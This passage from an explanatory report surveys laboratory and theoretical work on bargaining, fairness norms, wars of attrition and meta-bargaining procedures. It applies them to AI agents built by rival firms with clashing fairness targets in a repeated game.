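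Every player knew their own prize. Roth and Murnighan varied who also knew the other player's prize, and whether the players knew what their counterpart knew. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that when the $5 player did not know about the $20 prize, agreements clustered around the equal split of tickets, even when the $20 player knew both prizes. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared at 20/80.

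A set of lecture slides, *Nash Bargaining*, gives the share of pairs that failed to agree:

| Who knew both prizes | Each player knew what the other knew | Players were unsure what the other knew |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

In the first column of percentages, a second defensible split barely changed the rate of disagreement, which averaged about 18% when the $5 player knew both prizes and 17% otherwise. In the second column, the averages were about 30% and 13%. So the second split raised disagreement mainly when the players were also unsure what the other knew. Roth's explanation for the 33% is that the $20 player honestly doubted that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether that doubt was a bargaining ploy, just as an enforcer can't easily tell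 a sincere partner from an exploiter.

The $5 players who pressed for more tickets acted reasonably. When players were unsure what the other knew, informed $5 players got better terms but failed to reach agreement more often, so their average payoff was unchanged. Likewise, insisting and conceding had the same expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium between the two designers. Pairs of people failed less often than the 55% calculated for that equilibrium, but they could talk and revise their demands until the deadline.

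People also did not treat every unit of account as a basis for fairness. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews an earlier experiment that stated the prizes in chips. When players knew how many chips the other could win, but not what those chips were worth in money, they agreed on roughly equal chances of winning, however unequal the numbers of chips were. A program designed to equalize gains would equalize chips as readily as dollars, unless its designer specified which unit mattered.

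Roth and Schoumaker suspected that the choice between the two splits depends on what each bargainer expects the other to accept. To test this, they had each person play 25 games with prizes of $40 and $10, the first 15 of them secretly against a computer. In one condition the computer taught both sides to expect the $10 player to get about 80% of the tickets, and in another it taught them to expect an equal split. People then played each other, and could see how their counterpart had done in the last five computer games. They kept dividing the tickets in different ways, and people with different expectations earned different amounts.

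In those last ten games, though, people played only with others from their own condition, which would be called self-play if they were trained agents. The results show that a population can sustain either division, but not what happens when someone used to 80% meets someone used to 50%.

### Unequal returns and feuds

Lottery bargainers can refuse a deal but can't punish each other. Economists mostly study punishment with the public goods game, in which each member of a group divides tokens between a private account and a shared one that pays everybody. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017) gave each member of a six-person group 20 tokens per round. Three members earned 0.4 for every token anyone put into the shared account, and the other three earned 0.2.

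| Contributions | Each high-return member earns | Each low-return member earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Everyone contributes 20 | 48 | 24 | 216 |
| High-return members contribute 20, low-return members 5 | 30 | 30 | 180 |

The last two rows resemble (4,1) and (2,2) in the running game. One has the larger total and the other has equal earnings, and each type of member prefers a different one. Unlike on the running game's frontier, any member also earns more in a given round by contributing less, so the group needs some way to hold its members to a rule.

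In *Normative Conflict & Feuds* (2011), Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening let members of such groups punish each other and retaliate. They call a series of mutual retaliations a feud. Punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when members had unequal returns than when they had equal ones. The possibility of a feud sustained cooperation, but the cost of feuding cancelled the whole gain from cooperating. According to Gangadharan and colleagues, the high-return members in that experiment tried to enforce efficiency and the low-return members tried to enforce equality.

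This is the closest human counterpart to two enforcers with different targets. Someone who is fined after contributing what they think is fair may see the fine as an attack rather than as enforcement. The two agents in the three-action game that took turns attacking forever also mistook enforcement for an attack, though they had no emotions.

Anger probably makes people harsher than programs sometimes, since people may retaliate at a loss even when it gains them nothing. But people can also tire of a feud and stop retaliating. A program stops only if it has a condition for stopping, and one that punishes permanently has none. The finding that feuds start more easily between sincere parties therefore applies to programs better than measurements of how long feuds last or how much the parties lose do.

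Punishment was also less effective in unequal groups in other experiments. In *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment*, punishment raised contributions only when members started with equal amounts.

### Whether disagreement alone does the damage

Comparing equal groups with unequal ones doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement about fairness. Inequality might lower cooperation for another reason, such as making it harder for people to work out what to contribute. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, avoided this problem by making every group unequal and varying only whether its members agreed about fairness.

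Otten and colleagues recruited 192 people in Utrecht, who earned about €15 on average. Before assigning returns, they asked each person what the members of a three-person group ought to contribute if one member earned 0.75 per token and the other two earned 0.5. Nearly all the answers lay between equal contributions and equal earnings. They then formed 64 groups, some of like-minded people and some with one dissenter, without telling anyone how they had chosen the groups. The groups played ten rounds, and after each one members could pay 1 to take 3 from someone else.

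Disagreement did no measurable harm. Contributions averaged 13.6 tokens out of 20 in the like-minded groups and 14.2 in the divided ones, a difference easily explained by chance, and punishment was similar. The average of the members' views predicted how much a group contributed.

The punishments help explain why. Members punished free-riders of either type, but they hardly punished low-return members who contributed at least 10 tokens, the amount the equal-earnings rule requires when the high-return member contributes everything. Many of the people who chose not to punish them thought that low-return members should contribute more, but didn't impose this view on someone who was following another reasonable one. Stastny and colleagues want agents to distinguish normative disagreement from defection in the same way.

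In a public goods game, that kind of tolerance is enough because the shared account pays out even if each member follows a different rule. In the report's running example, tolerant agents with different targets would still choose actions that don't match.

The result doesn't rule out feuds. Otten and colleagues hid punishers' identities so that nobody could take revenge on a particular person. There was also less at stake than in the six-person game. If everyone contributes 20, the high-return member earns 45 and the others earn 30. If the low-return members contribute only 10 each, all three earn 30. Moving from the first outcome to the second takes 15 from the high-return member and gives the low-return members nothing, whereas in the running game firm 2 doubles its payoff by getting (2,2) instead of (4,1). With 64 groups, the experiment also had only a 61% chance of detecting a medium-sized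 effect at group level, though it would very likely have detected a large one.

### Self-serving judgements of fairness

Otten and colleagues found that high-return and low-return members held roughly the same views about fairness, before and after playing. People can disagree about fairness even when they have no stake in the answer. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, surveyed uninvolved people and found conflicting views about fair contributions, based on efficiency, equality and equity.

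In other settings, people's views of fairness do follow their interests. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had pairs bargain under the threat of a strike that cost both sides money. Each side's idea of a fair outcome was biased towards its own interest, and the size of this bias strongly predicted how long the strike lasted.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a series of experiments on the same bias. In some of them, the researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, and gave both the same case materials. Because the roles were assigned randomly, the two sides did not differ beforehand in what they thought was fair. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate the evidence selectively,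 that the resulting bias causes negotiations to fail, and that correcting it makes failure less common. They also report a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but that evidence is less conclusive because negotiators may exaggerate what they consider fair for tactical reasons.

An agent that only executes a fairness rule has no such bias, but the person who picks the rule might. If firm 1's designer knows that the agent will be player 1, they may find the case for the largest total unusually convincing, and firm 2's designer may feel the same about equality. Even if both chose sincerely, their agents would then have the clashing targets (4,1) and (2,2). This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments was designing an agent, but it suggests that designers would disagree less often if they picked a rule before knowing which side they would be on.

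### Talking before playing

Gangadharan and colleagues tested whether people can settle such a conflict by talking. They recruited 246 students in Lyon, who earned €22.93 on average, and formed 41 groups of six that played for 20 rounds. In 27 groups, members who did better at an encryption task earned a higher return. In the other 14, everyone had a return of 0.3. Some groups of each kind could chat before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16, but their agreements were not binding. After each round, members could reward each other, paying 0.5 for every 1.5 the recipient gained.

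| | Contribution without chat | Contribution with chat | Earnings without chat | Earnings with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal returns | 5.4 | 19.6 | 25.6 | 46.4 |
| Unequal returns | 7.0 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 39.5 |

The figures are averages per member per round, and the highest possible average earnings were 49.3. Chat raised contributions in both equal and unequal groups, but only about half as much in the unequal ones.

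Of the 17 unequal groups that could chat, 16 adopted a rule with positive contributions and kept cooperation going, and one collapsed, so failure to agree does not explain why the unequal groups fell short. Four groups had everyone contribute everything, six chose the 20-and-5 rule that equalizes earnings, and six chose another rule, often one in between. They reached these agreements even though the two types of members differed in how they rated equal earnings in a survey afterwards. On a seven-point scale, low-return members gave equal earnings an average of 5.1 and high-return members gave it 4.1.

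Gangadharan and colleagues describe most of these outcomes as inefficient because the group total was below its maximum. But in 15 of the 16 groups that kept cooperating, the high-return members typically contributed all 20 tokens. Once they do, no other set of contributions makes both types better off, so the typical outcome in these groups was on the Pareto frontier. The chat had largely removed the waste that comes from pursuing incompatible rules. The groups still had to choose how to divide the gains, and most gave up some of the total for more equality.

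The researchers had expected everyone to contribute fully and the high-return members to use rewards to compensate the others. They call it a puzzle that groups rarely even discussed this solution. But an equality-minded group would have gained almost nothing by choosing it over the 20-and-5 rule. Each member earns about 43 per round with full contributions and the compensation scheme the researchers describe, and about the same under the 20-and-5 rule if members reward each other as much as is useful.

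It is unclear how much inequality limits the benefit of talking. Gangadharan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which communication helped unequal groups more than equal ones, as long as members knew each other's endowments or preferences. In their own experiment, groups could reward but not punish, so it doesn't show that talking would stop a feud already under way. The students could also change what they asked for after hearing from the others. An enforcer with a fixed target would still play the next move on its original path after receiving the same messages.

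## Holding out until the other side gives way

An agent that can change its demand may still delay doing so, because the other agent might give way first. Economists call this a war of attrition. Both sides lose by waiting, and the one that holds out longer gets the better deal. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) traces this view of bargaining to Schelling and Nash in the 1950s. Later models predict which side will probably concede first, based on what each side demands, how much it loses by waiting, and how likely it is to be unable to concede.

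### One player who might be stubborn

In a 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson described an insistent type, a player who always demands a fixed amount and never accepts less. He studied bargaining in which one player has a small chance of being this type and the other player certainly isn't. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains why the possibly insistent player gets nearly its whole demand when offers are frequent.

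Suppose there is a 1% chance that firm 2's agent will always insist on 2, while everyone knows that firm 1's agent is flexible. A flexible agent for firm 2 can make the same demand and hope to pass for an insistent one. Refusing makes sense for firm 1's agent only if it expects its partner to lower the demand soon. The longer the demand stays at 2, the more confident firm 1's agent becomes that its partner is insistent, so there is some latest date by which it will accept. Just before that date, even a flexible partner would hold out for the full 2. Firm 1's agent then gains nothing by waiting and should accept a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to the start.

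Firm 1's agent therefore gives in almost immediately, even if delay costs firm 2 much more.

### When both might be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) allowed for insistent types on both sides. Each flexible player begins by choosing an insistent type to imitate. If the two demands are incompatible, each player decides how long to keep up the imitation. A player that changes its offer reveals that it is flexible, and by Myerson's argument it must then accept the other's demand almost at once, so the only real decision left is when to concede. Abreu and Gul proved that this holds whatever the rules about who makes offers and when, provided both players can make them often.

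After the opening moment, each flexible player must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting slightly longer. This fixes how fast the other player concedes:

player 1's concession rate = r × (what player 2 loses per week by waiting) ÷ (what player 2 gains per week if player 1 concedes)

Here r is the rate at which the players discount the future. This version of the formula comes from *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007), which extends the model to players who keep playing a game and earning its payoffs while they bargain.

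Suppose firm 1 demands 3 and firm 2 demands 2, and both agents attack until one concedes by signing a binding contract for the other's target. Each agent has a 1% chance of being an enforcer that never concedes, and both firms discount the future at 10% a week.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff per week if its demand succeeds | 3 | 2 |
| Payoff per week if it concedes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Payoff per week while waiting | 1.33 | 0.67 |
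| Cost of waiting one more week | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Present value of winning instead of conceding | 10 | 5 |
| Rate at which the other side must concede to make waiting worthwhile | 1/15 per week | 1/6 per week |

Firm 1's agent therefore concedes at a rate of 1/6 per week and firm 2's at 1/15. The higher rate makes firm 1 the stronger side. Each agent's reputation, meaning the other side's estimate of the chance that it is an enforcer, grows while it holds out, because a flexible agent might have conceded by then. A flexible agent for firm 1 would have been more likely to concede, so each week that firm 1's agent holds out is stronger evidence that it can't concede. Its reputation would rise from 1% to 100% in about 28 weeks, while firm 2's would take about 69.

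In equilibrium, however, both reputations must reach 100% at the same time. Suppose firm 2's agent became certain in week 28 that it faced an enforcer. It would then concede immediately if it could. A flexible agent for firm 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before week 28, so firm 2's agent would no longer be willing to wait.

In the solution, firm 2's agent concedes at the start with a probability of 94%. If it doesn't, its reputation jumps from 1% to about 16%, which is just enough to catch up with firm 1's by week 28. A flexible agent for firm 1 gets about 2.94 on average, and one for firm 2 gets 1.5, the same as if it had conceded for certain.

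Firm 2 could offset its disadvantage by being more likely to have an enforcer, but it would need a 16% chance to match firm 1's 1%. If firm 1's chance were 0.01%, firm 2 would need 2.5%, about 250 times firm 1's chance. Reputations grow exponentially, so when both chances are small, the growth rates matter far more than the initial chances.

Different demands, or different behavior during the standoff, can change which side is likely to concede. The table below uses the same 1% chances and 10% discount rate.

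| Firm 1's demand | Firm 2's demand | Payoffs while waiting | Firm 1's concession rate | Firm 2's concession rate | Who concedes at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | (1.33, 0.67), both attack | 0.17 | 0.07 | Firm 2, with probability 94% |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 0), they never match | 0.30 | 0.20 | Firm 2, with probability 78% |
| 3 | 2 | (1, 1), both keep to their paths | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
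| 4 | 2 | (0, 0), they never match | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 4 | 1.5 | (0, 0), they never match | 0.20 | 0.30 | Firm 1, with probability 78% |

In the last row, firm 1 demands more and becomes the side that gives way. The larger demand leaves firm 2 with less to lose by waiting and gives firm 1 more to gain from holding out. Moderate demands therefore do better in Abreu and Gul's model.

When neither side concedes at the start, a flexible agent expects no more than it would get by conceding. In the fourth row, where the designers chose the utilitarian and egalitarian targets, firm 1 then gets 2 on average and firm 2 gets 1. Either target would have given both firms at least as much, because the standoff uses up the whole gain in dispute.

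If two firms have the same discount rate and the same chance of having an enforcer, the formula implies that the stronger side is the one whose proposal has the larger Nash product, with what the firms earn while waiting as the disagreement point. An agent that demands its share under the Nash rule therefore can't be the weaker side, whatever the other agent demands.

### How to choose a threat

What the players earn while waiting depends on their actions, so a player can try to choose an action that improves its position in the standoff. Abreu and Pearce found that the best choice is the one Nash recommended in a 1953 theory, which they call Nash bargaining with threats.

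In Nash's theory, each player first commits to a threat, which is an action or a random mixture of actions. The payoffs from carrying out the two threats become the disagreement point, and the Nash rule then determines the final payoffs. Since both players' threat payoffs affect the final division, a good threat hurts the other player without hurting the threatener too much, and it need not be the one that hurts the other player most.

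In the running game, if the threats would give (d1, d2), player 1's final payoff is 3 + (d1 − 2·d2)/2. The final payoffs for each pair of simple threats are:

| | Firm 2 threatens to play S | Firm 2 threatens to play B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 threatens to play B** | 3, 1.5 | 4, 1 |
| **Firm 1 threatens to play S** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Firm 1 does better by threatening B whatever firm 2 threatens, and firm 2 does better by threatening S. The disagreement point is therefore (0,0) and the solution is (3, 1.5).

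The attack strategies from the folk theorem are worse threats than insisting on one's preferred option. If firm 1 threatens to play B two weeks in three while firm 2 threatens to play S every week, the firms would sometimes match on S, which helps firm 2. The final payoffs would then be (2.67, 1.67), which gives firm 1 a third of a unit less than if it had insisted on B.

Abreu and Pearce proved that, in a repeated game with binding contracts, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach the solution of Nash's theory as the chance that either player is stubborn shrinks towards zero. The two chances must shrink at comparable rates, and each player's possible stubborn types must include one that always demands its payoff under Nash's theory and plays the matching threat. For firm 1, this type demands 3 and plays B every week until firm 2 agrees. Other stubborn types can follow more complicated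 plans, such as raising their demands over time or responding to the other player's actions, but a flexible player gains almost nothing by imitating them.

So a tiny doubt about whether the players can concede narrows the range of possible divisions to one. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, later gave Nash's theory a firmer foundation and used similar reasoning to select an equilibrium in repeated games with contracts. They noted that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's setting, where the players bargain only once.

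These results might encourage a designer to choose the Nash target, but they don't make it fairer. They predict where flexible players would end up, so a designer who believes in equal payoffs could accept the prediction and still think the outcome is unfair.

### Why the result needs contracts

Neither contracts nor stubborn types alone determine a unique division. Abreu and Pearce show that without stubborn types, a folk theorem applies to the efficient frontier even when the players can sign contracts.

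With a contract to alternate between B and S, firm 2 knows that it will get 1.5 from then on. Suppose instead that its agent concedes without a contract, by starting to alternate. Firm 1's agent then learns that its partner is flexible and can press for (4,1) next. Firm 2's agent might still get a good deal if both agents expect play to continue that way. Conceding therefore has no definite value without a contract, so we can't calculate which agent can hold out longer.

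Once both players have revealed that they are flexible, they are playing an ordinary repeated game with all the equilibria of the folk theorem. Abreu and Pearce cite a theorem by Chan (2000) showing that this multiplicity can remain when one player might be a stubborn type. Fanning and Wolitzky report that Abreu and Pearce later extended their prediction to games without contracts, but only by ruling out some equilibria that the players would want to renegotiate.

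This limits how far the theory applies to the agents in the running game, which can choose only B or S. Their owners could sign a contract, but then the owners would be bargaining instead of the agents.

### Stubborn types that look alike

Abreu and Pearce also assumed that stubborn players truthfully announce their whole strategy at the start. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, showed that their result depends heavily on this assumption. Without it, a player may face a "soft" type that looks just like a tough one at first but may later accept a poor offer.

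Wolitzky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A stubborn type defects every round, demands a payoff of 1 and never accepts less. If this is the only stubborn type, two flexible players each get exactly 1, however unlikely the type is.

Now suppose that only one stubborn player in ten is tough and the other nine are soft. A soft player also defects and demands 1, but it occasionally accepts an offer that leaves it with nothing, so its opponent has a reason to demand 2 and wait. At a discount rate of 10% per round, the opponent waits about 23 rounds before it is sure that the player is tough and accepts the demand for 1.

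This makes imitating the tough type a bad plan. A flexible player that tries it earns nothing for 23 rounds and 1 per round afterwards, which is worth only as much as earning 0.1 per round from the start. It would rather reveal that it is flexible and accept any division that gives it more than 0.1 per round. Flexible players can therefore split the total of 2 in almost any way in equilibrium, from nearly (0.1, 1.9) to nearly (1.9, 0.1).

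Wolitzky's general theorem covers every finite two-player game in which one player's best payoff falls as the other's rises. Whatever the initial beliefs about stubborn types, adding enough soft types without changing the total chance of stubbornness makes almost any efficient division above the security values possible. Abreu and Pearce's prediction still holds if soft types are rare enough compared with tough ones, but to use it, a designer would have to know how common each kind is.

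Abreu and Pearce assume that an agent's type is visible from the start. Publishing the agent's code could make it visible, but would also reveal that a soft agent is willing to concede. If the code isn't published, firm 1's agent may be right to keep fighting an apparent enforcer in the hope that it will concede.

### How people behave in these contests

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. Each person bargained with either another person or a computer that never changed its demand, without knowing which. Fanning and Wolitzky report that people made the computer's demand more often than in a control condition without computers, so they apparently saw the benefit of passing for a stubborn player. But many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the model predicts.

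Negotiations outside the laboratory fit the model less well. Wolitzky notes in a lecture that, in field data, one side rarely gives in completely, and compromises are more common than a war of attrition predicts. In the model, any softening of a demand leads to a full concession, but people can often lower a demand a little without the other side taking everything.

The option to walk away can also change the contest. Pei (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining II*, presents a result by Compte and Jehiel about players whose outside option is better than conceding but worse than what ordinary bargaining would give them. Such a player would leave rather than concede to a stubborn opponent, so a flexible opponent gains nothing by pretending to be stubborn. For example, if firm 1 demanded 4, firm 2 would refuse the remaining 1 if another customer would pay it 1.2. In an experiment that Fanning and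 Wolitzky describe, outside options reduced imitation of stubborn players but didn't make bargaining more efficient, because people walked away too often.

### Agents that cannot concede

All these predictions of agreement rely on most players being flexible. Abreu and Gul's model includes stubborn players mainly to give flexible players something to imitate. If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, two stubborn players meet only once in 10,000 pairings. In the model, both players get nothing if neither ever concedes.

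Two programmed enforcers will never reach agreement, because neither will give way, however clear it becomes that the other won't. If half of each side's agents were enforcers, this would happen in a quarter of all pairings. In the running game with demands of 3 and 2 and mutual attack, a flexible agent would give way within about four weeks, by which time it would be certain that it faced an enforcer.

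An enforcer that punishes permanently is even worse, because conceding no longer helps after a single clash. Myerson's insistent type accepts whenever the other side offers what it demands, so a flexible partner can always end the dispute. A designer who wants a tough agent should at least make it stop punishing once the partner concedes.

Designers nevertheless have a reason to build agents that can't concede, provided the other side finds out in time. Suppose firm 1 publicly deploys an enforcer for (3, 1.5) before firm 2's designer has chosen a target. Firm 2's designer then does best to build an agent that follows the alternation. If firm 2 had moved first with an enforcer for (2, 2), firm 1's designer would have given way instead. In the one-shot game of choosing targets, moving first rather than second is worth 1 a week to firm 1 and 0.5 to firm 2.

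A player can benefit from announcing a commitment even if it probably won't become binding. In *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, Wolitzky (2012) calculated how much a player can guarantee itself by announcing a bargaining position that might become binding, assuming only that its opponent is rational. The player can secure 30% of the surplus if the chance of becoming bound is 1 in 10, and 13% if the chance is 1 in 1,000. It does best by announcing a demand that rises over time to make up for the delay.

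If both designers see this advantage, both may hurry to commit. Miettinen (2022) reports in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* that some waste can be unavoidable when commitments are costly and may fail. The two firms may each deploy an agent before hearing about the other's. Neither firm then gets the advantage of moving first, and neither agent can back down. A penalty for each concession a side demands would weaken the incentive to commit, but the designers would have to build it in before the agents meet.

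## Agreeing in advance on which fairness rule to use

Designers can avoid a standoff between enforcers by giving both agents the same target before the agents meet. They can agree on a fairness rule, or they might each choose the same one without communicating because it stands out. If neither designer will give up their own rule, they can adopt a procedure that takes both rules and returns one division, or draw lots.

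### Rules that stand out

A focal point works because each side expects the other to notice it too. The running game has at least three candidates: the equal payoffs of (S,S), the large total of (B,B), and taking turns. A designer looking for the obvious choice could reasonably pick any of them.

Appealing to symmetry doesn't help much. In raw payoffs, the equal outcome is (S,S). But if we measure each firm's payoff as a fraction of the most it can get, (B,B) becomes (1, 1/2) and (S,S) becomes (1/2, 1). The game now looks symmetric, and the equal outcome is to alternate between them. Schelling argued in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1959) that rational expectations cannot justify symmetry in the solution to a bargaining game. On that view, players may well expect equal treatment from each other, but rationality alone doesn't require them to.

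The published theory of bargaining might provide a focal point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers parties who have to guess which division the others will aim for. It argues that economists have probably already discovered the most plausible and easily found rules, so other people who look for a rule are more likely to arrive at one of those. It then discusses two popular candidates, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which give the same target in the running game but different targets in many others.

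In *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, Steinerberger (2026) calculated how far apart the well-known rules can be. Each player's payoff runs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at that player's best outcome, and the distance between two rules is the largest straight-line distance between the outcomes they select in the same game.

| Rules | Largest distance |
|---|---|
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.372 |
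| Nash and continuous Raiffa | 0.206 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and continuous Raiffa | 0.192 |
| Nash and equal-area | 0.280 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-area | 0.094 |
| Utilitarian and either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.707 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules differ most in a game where player 2 can have its maximum while player 1 still gets half of its own. The Nash rule selects that outcome, (0.5, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (0.667, 0.667). The continuous Raiffa rule builds a deal in tiny steps and divides each step in proportion to what each player could still gain, which leads to about (0.6, 0.8). It is a natural compromise because its outcome is never much more than 0.2 from either of the others. The equal-area rule draws a line from the disagreement point that divides the feasible set into two equal areas. Its outcome also lies between those of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky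 rules, but much closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky.

The utilitarian rule differs most from the others. In the most extreme case, the total payoff is highest where player 1 gets its maximum and player 2 gets almost nothing, but it is only very slightly higher there than elsewhere on the frontier. The utilitarian rule still selects that point, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules divide the gains almost equally.

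Close targets help agents that tolerate small differences, but they don't help enforcers. In the version of the running game where firm 1 has another customer who would pay it 1 a week, the Nash target requires (B,B) in 75% of weeks and the Kalai–Smorodinsky target in 57%. Even if the agents align their cycles as well as possible, they mismatch in about 18% of weeks. If punishment is permanent, the first mismatch ends cooperation.

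### What an agreement has to specify

Designers who can talk to each other don't need to guess which fairness rule the other will use. Both firms would do better under either target than in a clash, so both designers have a reason to agree. But each also has a reason to hold out for the target that favors its own firm, and this reason is stronger the longer the agents will run. Stastny and colleagues compare incompatible norms in AI systems to the disagreements about fairness that hinder international cooperation on climate policy, where governments can negotiate for years.

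In the same 1959 paper, Schelling complained that bargaining theorists almost never define what they mean by an agreement. The two designers could easily make the same mistake. If they agree only to "use the egalitarian rule", they can still compute different targets from different disagreement points or units. Their agreement therefore has to fix the rule, the disagreement point, the units, the payoffs of the game and the path, including who gets their favorite first.

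Designers who agree on a scale-invariant rule have fewer details to specify. With the Nash rule, neither the units nor the choice between (0,0) and the security values changes the target in the running game, so the designers would mainly have to agree on whether to start with B or S. They would still need to tell each other about outside customers.

If both designers already know the game, they can do without a rule and program both agents to play B in odd weeks and S in even weeks. A rule becomes useful when the agents will face games that nobody has seen yet, for example after prices change or new products appear. Agreement may also be easier then, because neither designer knows which side the rule will favor. If each firm is equally likely to be player 1 or player 2 in the running game, it can expect 2.5 a week under the utilitarian rule, 2.25 under the Nash rule and 2 under the egalitarian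 rule. Both firms would choose the utilitarian rule, even if they valued each week's earnings at their square root.

A firm that was then in player 2's position year after year would get 1 a week and might regret signing. It could quietly deploy a new agent that insists on (2,2). Each designer would therefore need a way to check which agent the other is running. They would also have to test what the agents learned, since training on an agreed rule doesn't always produce the agreed target.

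### Cutting away excessive demands

If the designers can't agree on a rule, they might still agree on how to combine two rules. Economists call this meta-bargaining. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) proposed a procedure in which each player names a fairness rule and demands the payoff that the rule gives it. The procedure then removes every payoff pair that would give either player more than it demanded. The players apply their rules to the remaining pairs, make new demands, and repeat.

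The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select the same point in the running game, so that game can't show how the procedure works on them. Suppose instead that the firms split one unit of money, as in the earlier pie example, and get nothing without a deal. Firm 1's utility is the square root of its share and firm 2's utility equals its share, so the frontier is u2 = 1 − u1². The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (0.618, 0.618) and the Nash rule selects (0.577, 0.667). Firm 1 proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands a utility of 0.618, while firm 2 proposes Nash and demands 0.667. Both demands can't be met, because if firm 1 gets 0.618, firm 2 can get at most 0.618.

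After the cut, the most firm 1 can get is 0.618 and the most firm 2 can get is 0.667. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both the same fraction of their maximum, so u2 must now be 1.079 times u1, and firm 1's demand falls to 0.597. The Nash point is still available and still has the largest product, so firm 2 demands 0.667 again. Further cuts bring firm 1's demand down to 0.587, then 0.582, and the distance to its Nash payoff of 0.577 roughly halves each time. The demand can't settle above 0.577. If it did, the rule would be giving firm 1 all of its remaining maximum and firm 2 only part of its own, but the rule requires equal fractions.

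Firm 2 never has to lower its demand because the Nash rule satisfies contraction independence, meaning that removing deals the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice. Van Damme allowed only rules that are Pareto optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive, the last meaning that a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Within this class, only the Nash rule satisfies contraction independence, so only a player using it can keep its demand unchanged in every game.

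Van Damme proved that the Nash rule is the only allowed rule that is an equilibrium in every bargaining game, meaning that when both players name it, neither can gain by switching to another rule. In the money example, if both firms named Kalai–Smorodinsky, firm 2 could raise its payoff from 0.618 to 0.667 by switching to Nash.

The procedure can waste value when each firm names the rule that gives it less. If firm 1 names Nash and firm 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands are 0.577 and 0.618. The cut removes everything above those demands, so the firms end up with (0.577, 0.618), although firm 2 could have had 0.667 without firm 1 getting less. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the procedure isn't always Pareto optimal and constructs a modified version for which the same conclusions about the Nash rule hold.

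### Rules that the cutting procedure cannot move

This result depends heavily on the restriction on rules. In the running game, with (0,0) as the disagreement point, every rule that van Damme allows selects (3, 1.5), because rescaling makes the game symmetric. Two designers who accept scale invariance, symmetry and efficiency will therefore agree on the outcome of that game. The conflict comes from the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, which van Damme's class excludes because they compare the two firms' payoffs directly.

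The procedure does not resolve that conflict. Suppose firm 1 proposes the Nash rule and demands 3, while firm 2 proposes the egalitarian rule and demands 2. The cut removes only outcomes that give firm 1 more than 3. Among the remaining outcomes, (3, 1.5) still has the largest product and (2, 2) still gives the firms equal payoffs, so both firms repeat their demands forever. If firm 1 proposes the utilitarian rule and demands 4, the cut removes nothing.

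A designer who proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky against the egalitarian rule does worse. Firm 1's demand falls from 3 to 2.57, 2.35 and 2.22, and eventually to 2, so firm 2 gets everything it asked for. This happens because the egalitarian rule satisfies contraction independence and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't. This technical difference is not evidence that equality is fairer.

Other procedures raise the minimum payoffs instead of lowering the maximum. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes a procedure that improves the disagreement point at each stage and ends on the Pareto frontier. Suppose each stage guarantees each firm the smaller of its two proposed payoffs. With proposals of (3, 1.5) and (2, 2), the new disagreement point is (2, 1.5). The Nash rule then selects (2.5, 1.75) and the egalitarian rule selects (2.33, 1.83). The gap between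 the proposals is now a sixth of its original size, and repeating the step leads to (2.4, 1.8), which the firms can reach by playing (B,B) in one week out of five.

This version resolves the deadlock, but it favors a different kind of rule, such as the utilitarian one, whose proposal never changes when the disagreement point rises. If firm 1 proposes the utilitarian rule, the egalitarian proposal moves step by step towards (4,1) and firm 2 eventually concedes everything. A designer who believed in the Nash rule could therefore raise firm 1's payoff from 2.4 to 4 by claiming to be a utilitarian.

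### Choosing the procedure

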